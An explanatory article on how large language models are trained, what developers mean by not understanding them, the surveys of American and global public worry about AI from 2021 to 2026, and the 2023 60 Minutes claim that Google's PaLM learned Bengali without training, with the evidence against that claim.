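# Public fear of advanced AI and what experts say about not understanding it

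## How AI models are made, and what experts mean by not understanding them

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do things people associate with human thought, such as writing, translating or recognising a face. Since late 2022, most public discussion of AI has been about chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These run on large language models, which take in text and produce text in reply. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that more Americans now use chatbots than ever before, but that their views of AI lean negative, even among younger adults.

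Some of the people who build these models say they do not fully understand them. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a research summary from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, includes the sentence "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do". The sentence has a narrow technical meaning. Out of context, it can sound like an admission of carelessness or suggest that developers have lost control of the models. The lack of understanding comes from how developers make language models, which differs from how they make most other software.

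### How developers train a language model

A programmer who writes a payroll program writes the rule for each deduction and can point to the line that produced any figure on a payslip. Developers of a language model instead write a very large calculation with adjustable numbers, called weights, and a much shorter procedure that adjusts the weights until the calculation does what they want. They write no rules for grammar, geography or politeness. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts, describes the calculation as layers of connected nodes, loosely modelled on the neurons of a brain. Each weight sets the strength of one connection. A large model has billions of weights, which start out random, so the untrained model produces gibberish.

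Before training starts, workers collect text from across the internet, remove duplicates and filter out some of the harmful material. During training, the computer feeds the model an enormous number of passages from this text, each with the next word hidden (strictly a "token", which may be a word or a piece of one), and the model calculates a probability for every word that might come next. Suppose the passage is "The kettle began to" and the hidden word is "boil". The training procedure assigns a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave "boil", which is about 3.9 for a probability of 2% and about 0.5 for 60%. A method from calculus then works out, for every weight in the model, whether raising or lowering it slightly would reduce the penalty, and the procedure moves the weight a tiny step in that direction. In symbols, a weight w becomes w − η·(∂L/∂w), where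 L is the penalty, ∂L/∂w is how fast the penalty rises as w rises, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step.

The computer then repeats this across billions or trillions of examples. Developers call this stage pre-training, and Bengio and colleagues say it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. No person reviews the individual adjustments. The only goal is a smaller penalty, and whatever helps achieve that ends up in the weights. Spelling helps because the hidden words are spelled correctly. Some arithmetic helps too, because a text that contains "36 + 59 =" usually continues with 95.

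Pre-training teaches a model to continue text, which is not the same as answering questions, so developers train it further. They show it examples of good answers, or reward outputs that human raters prefer or that a computer can check, such as the solution to a maths problem. All of this adjusts the same weights as pre-training. The psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2026) stresses this in *Six misconceptions about large language models* because many people imagine the later training as a removable filter over a neutral machine. Companies do put separate filters around a finished model, but the later training does not add a separate layer that anyone could remove.

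Once training ends, the weights stay fixed, so the model does not learn during a conversation, although the product around it may store notes about the user and add them to later prompts. To write a reply, the model computes probabilities for the next word, a small hand-written program picks one, and the process repeats with that word added. The program can always pick the most probable word, or it can pick at random among the likely ones, with more probable words picked more often.

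### What they know about the result

Developers therefore know a good deal about their models. They wrote the training procedure, and they know the design of the calculation. Most leading models use a design called the transformer, which lets the model draw more heavily on the earlier words that matter most for the next one. Developers can also look up the exact value of every weight, and they can test the finished model as often as they like and count how many exam questions it gets right.

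The people who build a model mostly do not know what its weights represent. The weights are not labeled, and a fact such as the date of a battle is not stored in one place where an engineer could find it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an image-processing model whose first layers may come to respond to edges and simple shapes, and whose deeper layers may come to respond to combinations of these, such as faces. Training produces these responses without a designer specifying them, so researchers have to study the model afterwards to learn what a given layer responds to.

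Developers also usually cannot say why a model gave a particular answer. Someone could in principle follow every multiplication between a question and its answer, but they would end up with a list of billions of operations and no reason that a human would recognise.

Secrecy is a separate problem from not understanding the models, though people confuse the two. Bengio and colleagues complain that the public and policymakers know little about how companies build and test most advanced models. Companies could change that at any time by publishing more, but they could not publish an explanation of a model's answers because they don't have one themselves.

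Interpretability is research that tries to supply this explanation by studying a model's internal workings. In work from March 2025, Anthropic researchers examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, adds 36 and 59. They found that it uses two parallel paths, one that estimates the rough size of the sum and one that works out the last digit exactly, which together give 95. Nobody designed this method, and it differs from both recalling a memorised addition table and using the longhand method that children learn. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described the longhand method, including carrying the one. Because a model's account of its workings can be wrong in this way, it can't replace studying them directly.

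The same researchers asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found an internal pattern that appeared to stand for Texas, replaced it with the pattern for California, and saw the answer change from Austin to Sacramento. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing the supposed cause changed the answer. But even on short prompts, the method captured only a fraction of the computation, and a person needed several hours to work through a prompt of a few dozen words. By late 2026, interpretability research had narrowed the gap in understanding but not closed it.

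### Opacity and unpredictability

When experts say "we don't understand it" about an AI model, they can mean two things. One is opacity, which means that people can run and test the model but cannot explain in detail why it produces a given output. An opaque system is also called a "black box". The other is unpredictability, which means that developers cannot say in advance what the model will do in a new situation.

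Aspirin went on sale in 1899, and doctors could predict quite well what a tablet would do for a headache, but nobody explained how it worked until the pharmacologist John Vane did so in 1971. By contrast, anyone can understand how a lottery machine works by watching the numbered balls tumble, but no one can predict which ball will drop next.

The language model Claude could add numbers correctly before researchers traced how it did so. The software that picks each word is well understood, but it can choose at random, so the same question may get different answers at different times. Developers can turn that randomness off, but someone may still type a prompt unlike any the developers have tried, and they have to run the model to learn how it responds.

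An engineer who understood a model's mechanism could sometimes predict where it would fail. Fortune (2025), reporting on research at Anthropic, made this connection when it described models as black boxes and said this makes it hard to predict when they will "hallucinate", that is, state falsehoods with confidence. But understanding the mechanism only partly solves the problem of prediction. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude declines to answer questions by default, and that an internal pattern marking a name as familiar switches this default off. When a name triggers the pattern but the model has no facts to go with it, the model makes something up. The researchers could cause this error deliberately, and got Claude to say quite consistently that an unknown man called Michael Batkin plays chess. A developer who knows this mechanism can identify the sort of question likely to cause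 errors, but not the specific names that will. A developer who doesn't know it can still measure how often the model invents things by testing it.

A person who fears that AI will do something nobody foresaw is worried about unpredictability. An expert's remark that the models are opaque is relevant to that fear, but does not show whether it is justified.

### What the public thinks happens inside

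Few listeners have this account of training in mind when an expert speaks. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults what happens when someone asks a tool like ChatGPT a question. Of these, 45% thought it looks up an exact answer in a database, 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a human in the background writes each reply. Only 28% chose the right answer, that it guesses the next words from patterns it has learned. Punya Mishra calculated these figures from the institute's public data in *How do people think AI works?* (2026). The margin of error is 3.2 points either way.

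Another question asked how AI systems learn to write. Of those surveyed, 39% said the systems read huge amounts of text, 33% said programmers wrote down the rules, and 23% said people typed in answers to millions of questions. Graduates and frequent users did better than others on this question. On the first question, though, regular users answered almost the same as everyone else, with 27% picking next-word guessing and 44% the database.

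The database picture has some basis. Language models can reproduce passages from their training text, especially famous ones, as Lin concedes, and some chatbots can search the web before they reply. A respondent with that in mind might have picked the database in good faith. Most replies, however, recombine patterns from many sources rather than retrieving a stored entry. The picture also appears in smaller studies. One participant in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), which examined how people judge a model's abilities from a few of its answers, supposed that the model had "a database of regular and already answered questions".

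Someone who thinks an AI model looks up its answers in a database or follows a script will be startled when its makers say they don't know how it works. If people had written the answers or the script, the company could read them, so not knowing would mean that the company had lost track of its own records or that the machine had begun to do things nobody put into it. The admission is much less startling to someone who knows that the model is made by automatically adjusting billions of weights, because nobody wrote the rules it follows.

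There is some evidence that people who don't understand how the technology works tend towards the more alarming interpretation. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) summarises a study by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro of how users react when a chatbot's answer makes no sense. Those with a background in computer science, or long experience of the tools, treated the answer as an error and carried on. Novices saw it as something the system had done of its own accord, and came away with a sense of the uncanny and a general fear of AI. The study concerned odd replies rather than statements by experts, so it is only suggestive. Mishra's analysis also does not link how respondents pictured the technology to how worried they were. A better understanding might also remove the surprise without reducing the worry, since learning that nobody wrote the system's rules is not especially reassuring.

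### Dread and unfamiliarity

Psychologists were studying why some hazards frighten people more than others long before chatbots existed. *Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987), an article in *Science*, reviewed studies in which people rated many activities and technologies, including nuclear power, on scales such as how new the hazard is, how well science understands it and how much control an exposed person has over it. Researchers call this the psychometric approach. The scales tended to fall into two groups, with the ratings in each group rising and falling together. Slovic called one group "dread", which covers how uncontrollable, catastrophic and deadly a hazard seems, and nuclear weapons scored highest on it. He called the other "unknown risk", which covers how far a hazard is unobservable, new, not understood by science and slow to show its harm.

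Dread predicted better than unfamiliarity how risky laypeople thought a technology was and how strictly they wanted governments to regulate it. Unfamiliarity mattered most when something went wrong. Slovic observed that a train wreck with many deaths may cause little wider disturbance, because people know what trains are. A small accident in a system that seems poorly understood can cause much more, because people take it as a sign of worse to come. Researchers have since used the approach to study gene technology, climate change and other subjects, and *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) applies it to the views that the public and academic specialists hold about AI.

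When people who build or study AI say publicly that they don't understand how it works, they describe unfamiliarity almost word for word. One of Slovic's scales for it is whether science understands the hazard. Such statements don't by themselves concern dread. An engineer who says that nobody can explain how a model adds two numbers has made no claim about catastrophe or control. Claims that AI could escape human control or kill everyone do concern dread, and a speaker can easily make both kinds of claim in the same interview.

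This suggests the hypothesis that statements about opacity make AI seem stranger but, on their own, add only modestly to unease, and that alarm rises much more when a claim about lost control comes with them or an accident follows. This could be wrong for several reasons. People may not mind an opaque system as long as it works, just as they did not mind aspirin. Their views of AI may be so settled that expert statements don't change them. Or the real cause may be usefulness. Studies in Slovic's tradition keep finding that people who see less benefit in a technology see more risk in it, so someone who gets nothing out of chatbots may feel uneasy whether or not the makers understand them. Experiments that give different texts to randomly chosen groups can distinguish some of these possibilities, but reactions to a television interview or a founder's essay can't, because nobody knows what the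 audience would have thought without it.

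## What people say worries them: surveys from 2021 to 2026

Since November 2021, Pew Research Center has asked American adults six times whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. The figures below for all adults come from Pew's full results (Pew Research Center, 2026), and those for two age groups come from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026).

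| Survey | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited | More concerned, ages 18–29 | More concerned, ages 50–64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 31% | 41% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 29% | 43% |
| August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 42% | 59% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 39% | 56% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% | 52% |
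| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 55% | 47% |

Almost all of the rise in concern among adults overall came between December 2022 and August 2023. The four readings since then are within two points of each other. The June 2026 survey has a margin of error of plus or minus 1.8 points, so chance could explain these differences.

Pew changed its question after the 2021 survey, which asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began by explaining that these programs learn tasks people usually do, such as recognising speech. From December 2022 it asked about "artificial intelligence (AI)". The results before and after the change differ by only one point. The new wording can't account for the jump between December 2022 and August 2023, because Pew used identical wording in both surveys.

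### The jump of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Pew Research Center's December survey began twelve days later, when most people had not yet tried it. In 2023, 18% of adults told Pew they had used it. The first wave of public warnings from experts came in the same months. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

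Either development could have made people more worried, and Pew's series can't be used to separate their effects because the whole country went through both at once. Data from other countries doesn't help much. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that attitudes across the countries surveyed have changed little since a sudden shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which it attributes to the arrival of ChatGPT. But the warnings also made international news in those months.

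In its own analysis from August 2023, Pew Research Center said only that concern had risen alongside awareness. The share of adults who had heard or read a lot about AI rose from 26% to 33% over the period. If warnings were the main cause, one might expect concern to have risen most among these people, who had presumably come across more of them. According to a passage of the analysis reproduced by the news site OODA Loop, the share who were more concerned than excited rose by 16 points, to 47%, among people who had heard a lot, and by 19 points, to 58%, among people who had heard a little. This is weak evidence against warnings being the main cause, since people who had heard a lot were probably also more likely to be young and to have tried ChatGPT, and either could have offset the effect of what they heard.

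After August 2023 both possible causes grew stronger, but overall concern did not change. By February 2026, 44% of adults used ChatGPT, although Pew changed that question slightly in 2026. In June 2025, 47% had heard a lot about AI, according to Pew Research Center (2025). Warnings also grew stronger, and by autumn 2026 even leaders of the companies building the most advanced models were calling for a slowdown, according to *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. If each new warning had alarmed more people, Pew's figure for concern should have kept rising. People open to persuasion may have made up their minds by mid-2023, or the effects of warnings and everyday use may have cancelled out.

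### Movement beneath the flat total

The figure for all adults held steady partly because age groups moved in opposite directions. Between August 2023 and June 2026, concern rose by 13 points among people under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. McClain and Park point out that, for the first time, a majority of the youngest group say they are more concerned than excited. Single age groups have smaller samples and larger margins of error, but shifts this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

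Pew's question also doesn't measure how worried people are. Someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is very frightened in 2026 would give the same answer both times. Polls that measure the strength of worry have found some increase. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that 63% of registered voters polled in December 2025 said they were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points in two years. The poll had 1,001 respondents and a margin of error of 3 points.

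A third series, by Bentley University and the polling company Gallup, is reported in Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). The share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Another 9% now think it does more good than harm, and 52% think it does equal amounts of each. Among adults under 30, the share who see more harm rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. So although Pew's total has been flat, it is too strong to say that unease stopped growing in 2023, especially among young people.

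Young adults worry about AI even though they are more familiar with it than older people are. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports that in June 2025, 62% of young adults had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with 32% of people aged 65 and over. Jobs are a more likely reason for their worry than unfamiliarity. McClain and Park report that 73% of under-30s expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024. Concern about AI and pessimism about jobs rose together in this group, though that does not prove that one caused the other.

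### Reasons people give in their own words

In June 2025 Pew asked 5,023 adults to rate the risks of AI for society, and 57% called them high or very high. Pew then asked 1,515 of those people, about half, to give their main reason in their own words, and its staff sorted the answers into categories.

| Main reason for rating the risks high | Share of answers |
| --- | --- |
| AI erodes human abilities and connections | 27% |
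| Harm to the accuracy of information | 18% |
| Concerns about human control of AI | 17% |
| People will use AI for bad purposes, such as scams | 11% |
| Job loss | 9% |
| Distrust of AI or of technology companies | 9% |
| Safety, privacy and cybersecurity | 5% |
| Not knowing when one is dealing with AI | 2% |
| Harm to the environment | 2% |
| Inequality | 2% |
| No answer | 16% |

The table leaves out a few small or unclear categories. The shares add up to more than 100%, so some answers must have counted under more than one heading.

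Most of the people in the largest category said that AI makes us too dependent on it, lazy or less inclined to think. Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* quotes a woman in her thirties who argued that people tend "to seek the path of least resistance" and that overcoming difficulties forms character. Her objection would hold even if AI worked perfectly and its makers understood it completely. Kennedy and colleagues asked about this worry directly and found that 53% of adults expect AI to make people worse at thinking creatively, while 16% expect it to make them better.

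The worry about accuracy is also mostly about what people do with AI. Within that category, 11% of respondents mentioned the difficulty of telling what is real, including deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), and 6% mentioned misinformation. Only 3% mentioned mistakes that AI itself makes, such as hallucinations.

The answers about loss of control come closest to expert warnings. Some people fear that AI will take over (9%), and others say that nobody controls it (8%). Pew asked only people who rate the risks high, so 17% of them is roughly one American adult in ten. One man in his sixties wrote that the technology would "outpace our ability to anticipate outcomes". He was worried about unpredictability, but his complaint was that society would be too slow to regulate AI, and he didn't mention how models work inside.

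None of Pew's categories covers the worry that nobody understands AI. Pew didn't publish every answer, so some people may have given this reason and been counted under "AI is unproven, don't trust it" (6%), "no control over AI" or "other" (6%). But Pew listed reasons as rare as 1%, so this one would probably have had its own category if more than a handful of people had given it as their main reason.

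These reasons for worry predate ChatGPT. In November 2021, Pew asked people who were more concerned than excited about AI to explain why, and *How Americans think about artificial intelligence* (Pew Research Center, 2022) reports worries about lost jobs, privacy, AI surpassing human skills, misuse, over-reliance and a loss of human connection. The events of 2023 therefore seem to have increased the number of worried people more than they changed what people worry about. A plausible exception is the difficulty of telling real material from fake, which Pew's summary of the 2021 answers does not mention. This worry may be newer because ChatGPT and image generators made convincing fakes much easier to produce.

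### Jobs, and why pollsters get such different figures

Only 9% of Pew's respondents gave job loss as their main reason, but it ranks first in many other polls. Gallup found that 79% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. McClain and Park found that 71% expect this over 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, and Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 70% expect fewer job opportunities.

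Part of the gap exists because some questions ask what people expect rather than what they fear, and someone can expect fewer jobs without thinking it the worst thing about AI. The rest comes mostly from the form of the question. People answer an open question with what comes to mind first, but when pollsters read out a list, they also agree with worries they wouldn't have raised themselves. Prompted figures are therefore much higher for nearly every worry, including loss of control. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of more than 4,400 American adults in August 2025, 71% worried that AI would put too many people out of work permanently and 67% thought it would have consequences beyond our control, according to Futurism's *The Average Person Is Far More Scared of AI Than Excited*.

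Anthropic (2026), a company that sells AI, commissioned the largest survey that gave respondents a list of possible harms. The polling company YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Respondents marked which of 20 harms concerned them and rated their worry about each on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted anyone who chose "somewhat worried", the second-lowest rating, or higher as worried. On this measure, 64% worried about job loss, 56% about becoming unable to think for themselves, and 52% about misinformation. Less than half worried about each of the other 17 harms.

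Anthropic wrote the list of harms and set a low bar for counting someone as worried, so the ranking of the harms is more informative than the percentages. As in Pew's open answers, people feared misuse, such as crime, surveillance and terrorism, more often than they feared AI "going rogue". CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that even in September 2026, after a summer of security incidents, more respondents worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI doing so on its own, though most worried about both.

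The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, reports in *Americans want to feel in control of AI* that voters in its polling also lean towards economic disruption over loss of control when asked which worries them more.

Anthropic found that people who use AI every day at work worry less than people who never use it. Job loss worried 54% of daily users and 70% of those who never use AI, and dependence worried 46% and 62%. Using AI may reassure people, or optimistic people may start using it sooner. ChatGPT use more than doubled nationally between 2023 and 2026 but Pew's measure of concern did not fall, which is some evidence for the second explanation.

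### Distrust of the people in charge

Pew's February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults found that 63% think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% think it is advancing too slowly. It also found that 67% have little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024, and about six in ten lack confidence in American companies to develop and use it responsibly. Most (71%) expect AI to make their personal information less secure. Over the next 20 years, 40% expect AI to have a negative effect on society and 16% expect a positive one.

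Only 15% of people in Anthropic's survey trust AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed. The federal government got 20% and independent experts got 43%. Anthropic gains little by publishing this result, so the figure is hard to attribute to sponsor bias. In a May 2026 poll, CBS News (2026) asked what AI companies are trying to achieve by encouraging people to use AI. Respondents could pick more than one aim, and 78% said replacing human workers, 78% said giving themselves more power, and 71% said making scientific and medical advances, so many Americans think the companies have both good and bad aims.

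The figures on trust matter for expert testimony because many of the best-known people who warn about AI run the companies that the public trusts least. Experts as a group are also more hopeful than the warnings suggest. In a 2024 Pew survey, 56% of AI experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*.

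In October 2026, the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow. Pew's February result was similar, though not strictly comparable because Pew also offered "not sure", which 16% chose. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast, but most people in both parties wanted both protections. About four in ten Americans trusted neither party to handle AI.

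One respondent, a Minnesota truck driver named Ron Theusch, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He then brought up *The Terminator*, a film in which machines try to exterminate humanity, and said he had no way to control what happens. When Pew Research Center asked Americans in February 2026 which technology first comes to mind when they think of AI, only 8% named robots or science fiction, while 29% named chatbots (*What do Americans think AI is?*, 2026).

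### Where people are less worried

Americans are among the most worried about AI in the 25 countries Pew surveyed. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports the results, which come from asking about concern and excitement in the same way as the American series. Across the 25 countries, a median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited. About half were more concerned in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece.

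Excitement was not the most common answer in any country. It was highest in Israel, at 29%, followed by South Korea and Sweden at 22% and Nigeria at 20%, according to Gondola (2025), a website that carried a news report on the survey. The American figure was 10%. In many countries, people who had heard a lot about AI were more excited. Among South Koreans, 39% of those who had heard a lot were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little.

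Ipsos asks separately whether products using AI make people excited and whether they make them nervous, and it found the sharpest contrast between Asia and North America. In its 2026 survey, 64% of people in the Asia-Pacific countries were excited and 52% were nervous, compared with 29% and 65% in North America (Ipsos, 2026). The regions therefore differ more in excitement than in nervousness, and many people in Asia must feel both. Ipsos' *The British reserve* puts Britain near the North American end, with 29% excited and 62% nervous. Ipsos interviews people online, so in countries where many people are offline its samples lean towards the urban and better educated, which may make some Asian countries look keener than they are.

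Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), part of a yearly report on AI, also lists Southeast Asian countries among the most optimistic. But in 17 of the 28 countries that Ipsos surveyed in both 2025 and 2026, people became less likely to think that AI brings more benefits than drawbacks.

The leading chatbots are as opaque to South Koreans as to Greeks, so opacity alone can't explain why South Koreans are more excited about AI. Differences in what people expect AI to do for them, how much they trust those in charge and what they read in the news could all contribute. Warnings by American experts may also get less attention in some countries than in others, but neither Pew nor Ipsos measured that.

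### Control, and the missing worry about opacity

Many of the answers concern decisions other people make. Fears of job loss are about what employers will do with AI, and fears of scams are about criminals. People who say AI is moving too fast, or that they don't trust the companies or the government, are worried about who sets the pace and whether anyone will restrain them. Dependence on AI is partly different because people can resist it themselves, but schools and employers often decide whether they have to use AI.

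The word "control" also has more than one meaning in these polls. The 9% of Pew's respondents who wrote that AI would take over meant that machines might escape human authority, which is what experts mean by losing control. In the same survey, a majority of Americans said they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives, 61% wanted more control over how it is used, and 17% were comfortable with the control they had. Those answers were about people's own say over AI in their lives. The eight in ten who told AP-NORC that the government should keep AI under human control could have meant either, so journalists who cite that figure as proof that the public fears a machine takeover are reading too much into it.

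These worries about control are a form of what Slovic calls dread. Respondents said very little about whether scientists understand AI, which fits the hypothesis that statements about AI's opacity add little to unease on their own.

The Searchlight Institute's survey suggests that many people have never learned that AI is opaque, so opacity may be rare in the open answers more because people haven't heard about it than because it wouldn't worry them. Those who do know may mention only a worry that opacity contributes to. For example, someone who writes that nobody controls AI may believe this partly because its makers say they don't understand it, but Pew's categories would cover only the conclusion.

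## Google calls its AI a black box on television, April 2023

On 16 April 2023 Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, told Scott Pelley on *60 Minutes*, a news programme on the American network CBS, that people in his field do not fully understand how AI models produce their answers. Google had just released its chatbot Bard, two months after Microsoft linked its search engine to a chatbot. Pichai's statement was accurate, but the programme also included the false claim that a model had learned a language without any training in it. The interview fell in the eight months when Pew's measure of concern jumped, though Pew's figures can't show whether it contributed.

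### What viewers heard

Parts of the programme explained language models well. James Manyika, a Google senior vice-president, asked Pelley to finish the phrase "peanut butter and". Pelley answered "jelly", and Manyika said Bard works similarly, by predicting the most probable next word. He also said Bard isn't sentient. Pelley reported that Bard had recommended five economics books, none of which existed. But his narration was more dramatic than the interviews. In CBS News' transcript, *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*, he described Bard as "mostly self-taught" and said it was unsettling to use.

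The disputed passage lasts 75 seconds, according to the time codes in Rev's *Google's Developers on the Future of AI on 60 Minutes Transcript*. In a voice-over, Pelley said the most mysterious issue in AI was "emergent properties", and that some systems were teaching themselves skills nobody expected. His example was a Google program that adapted on its own after someone prompted it in the language of Bangladesh, "which it was not trained to know". Manyika then said that after "very few amounts of prompting in Bengali" the program could "translate all of Bengali". Pichai said everyone in the field calls an aspect of this a "black box", because developers can't quite tell why a model gave a certain answer or got something wrong. He added that they had some ideas and were getting better at it. Pelley objected that Google had still "turned it loose on society". Pichai replied, "I don't think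 we fully understand how a human mind works either."

Pelley said in a voice-over that the model had no training in Bengali, and the claim is still in CBS's published transcript. Neither Google executive said this on air. The programme cut from Manyika to Pichai without including the question Pichai was answering, so viewers would naturally have taken his "black box" remark as a comment on Bengali. But Pichai was describing how hard AI is to understand, not the unpredictability that the Bengali story was about.

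### How much Bengali was in the training data

Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher who once co-led Google's AI ethics team, objected on Twitter. The model in the footage was PaLM, the technology behind Bard, and Google's own paper on PaLM listed Bengali in its training data. BuzzFeed News reported the share as 0.026%, which sounds like almost nothing. But Google trained PaLM on 780 billion tokens, according to Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, a study of PaLM's training text. The amount of Bengali was therefore about

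780,000,000,000 × 0.00026 ≈ 203,000,000 tokens.

Even if each Bengali word took up four tokens, that is about 50 million words, or 500 novels of 100,000 words each.

Pichai (2022) gave a more accurate account when he demonstrated PaLM at Google's developer conference in May 2022. The demonstrators gave PaLM two sample questions in Bengali, with answers in Bengali and English, and then asked new ones. PaLM named the national song of Bangladesh, and Pichai told the audience this was "not that surprising", since one would expect to find that information in Bengali. He was impressed that PaLM "has never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English", that is, the same sentence in both languages. The television version wrongly described PaLM as having had no Bengali to learn from.

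After the broadcast, Google spokesperson Jason Post told BuzzFeed News that the company had never denied training PaLM on Bengali. He said Google had trained the model to complete sentences in many languages, and that it had learned to translate and answer questions on its own. This was a fair defence of Manyika's remarks, but it did not correct Pelley's.

But the narrower claim from 2022 was wrong too. In May 2023, a month after the broadcast, Briakou and colleagues reported that they had searched PaLM's training text for passages that mixed English with another language. They used one program to label the language of each word and another to match sentences with similar meanings, and found 43,046 pairs of matching English and Bengali sentences and more than 30 million pairs across the 44 languages they studied. The pairs came with the rest of the text, for example in scientific abstracts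 printed in two languages, and nobody had added them to teach translation. The counts are approximate, because the software makes mistakes, probably more of them in languages with less text online.

### What was still surprising

A conventional translation program needs a great many sentence pairs to learn from. Briakou and colleagues trained one on about 41 million French and English pairs. On a test of 1,012 sentences from Wikipedia, its French-to-English translations scored 42.0 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with a human translation. PaLM scored 35.4 translating from Bengali to English, with about a thousandth as many pairs in its training text.

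| | French | Bengali |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passages in that language alone | 109,994,921 | 826,933 |
| Sentence pairs with English | 6,618,381 | 43,046 |
| PaLM's score translating into English, no examples given | 44.9 | 30.8 |
| PaLM's score translating into English, five examples given | 47.2 | 35.4 |

PaLM's Bengali was clearly worse than its French, but by much less than the difference in training text might suggest. "All of Bengali" was still an exaggeration, since a thousand encyclopaedia sentences don't test how well a model handles dialect, poetry or a legal contract.

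Manyika's remark about prompting was also partly right. When the researchers asked PaLM to translate from English and labelled the target language with the English word "Bengali", about a third of its output was in the wrong language. When they used the language's own name, 99.5% of the output was in Bengali, and the translation score rose from 27.8 to 43.5 on a scale that compares short runs of letters. The new label brought out a skill that training had already produced. Mitchell had tweeted that a model trained on Bengali and prompted in Bengali will "quite easily slide into what it knows".

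The researchers also trained smaller versions of PaLM, with and without the passages that contained translations. Removing those passages cut the one-billion-weight model's score from 12.5 to 5.1 when it translated French, German, Spanish and Italian into English without examples. The eight-billion-weight model's score fell only from 24.0 to 22.2, which suggests that larger models depend less on ready-made translations. On Bengali and other languages with little training text, the eight-billion-weight model was close to useless, averaging 6.6 even with five examples, while the full PaLM, with 540 billion weights, averaged 35.4. The small models also trained on much less text, so size is not the only difference, but a developer who had tested only those models would have had little reason to expect the full PaLM's ability.

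PaLM did acquire a skill its developers had not aimed for, and they could not trace how its weights produced a translation, but neither fact means that it learned a language from nothing.

### How the story spread

*60 Minutes* promoted the broadcast the same day in a post, reproduced by Futurism, saying that an AI program had spoken "a foreign language it was never trained to know". Quartz reported that the system "taught itself Bengali". The Business Standard in Bangladesh published *Google AI teaches itself Bangla*, which credited Bard instead of PaLM. International Business Times UK went further with the headline *Google's AI shocks engineers by learning new language without human assistance*.

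Some details changed as journalists repeated the story. Manyika had said that the model needed a little prompting, but Young wrote in *Google CEO admits he doesn't 'fully understand' how AI chat bot works* that the chatbot had learned a new language "unprompted". Analytics India Magazine's *Did Google Bard Really Learn Bengali On its Own?* explained Mitchell's correction but credited Pichai with Pelley's line that the model had not been trained to know Bengali.

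Some outlets corrected the claim. The Daily Beast dismissed it and quoted Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, who hoped a journalist would use the segment as a case study in how not to cover AI. Asia News Network's *Google's AI apparently learned Bangla without any training* (2023) put the false claim in its headline and the correction directly underneath.

The phrase "taught itself" was in use before Bard. In 2016, Google researchers trained a system to translate between English and Japanese and between English and Korean, then found that it could translate tolerably between Japanese and Korean. The World Economic Forum (2017) wrote that the system had "taught itself" to do this. The phrase is loosely true of every language model, since nobody writes the model's rules, and this makes it hard to correct. But someone who doesn't know about the training text could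 easily take it to mean that the machine decided to learn something.

The clip went viral again at the end of January 2026, almost three years after the broadcast. NDTV's *Amid Claims Around Sentient AI, Sundar Pichai's Comment On Models "Unexpected Capabilities" Viral Again* (2026) linked its return to a debate about whether AI could be sentient, and mentioned Moltbook, a new social network on which only AI agents could post. It also explained that the model had already trained on text in many languages. A day later, Sfrijan (2026) told Romanian readers in *Google spune că AI-ul său a învățat bengali fără a fi programat* that Google had admitted its chatbot could use Bengali without being programmed to. The article included Mitchell's correction further down, but didn't indicate that the interview was from 2023.

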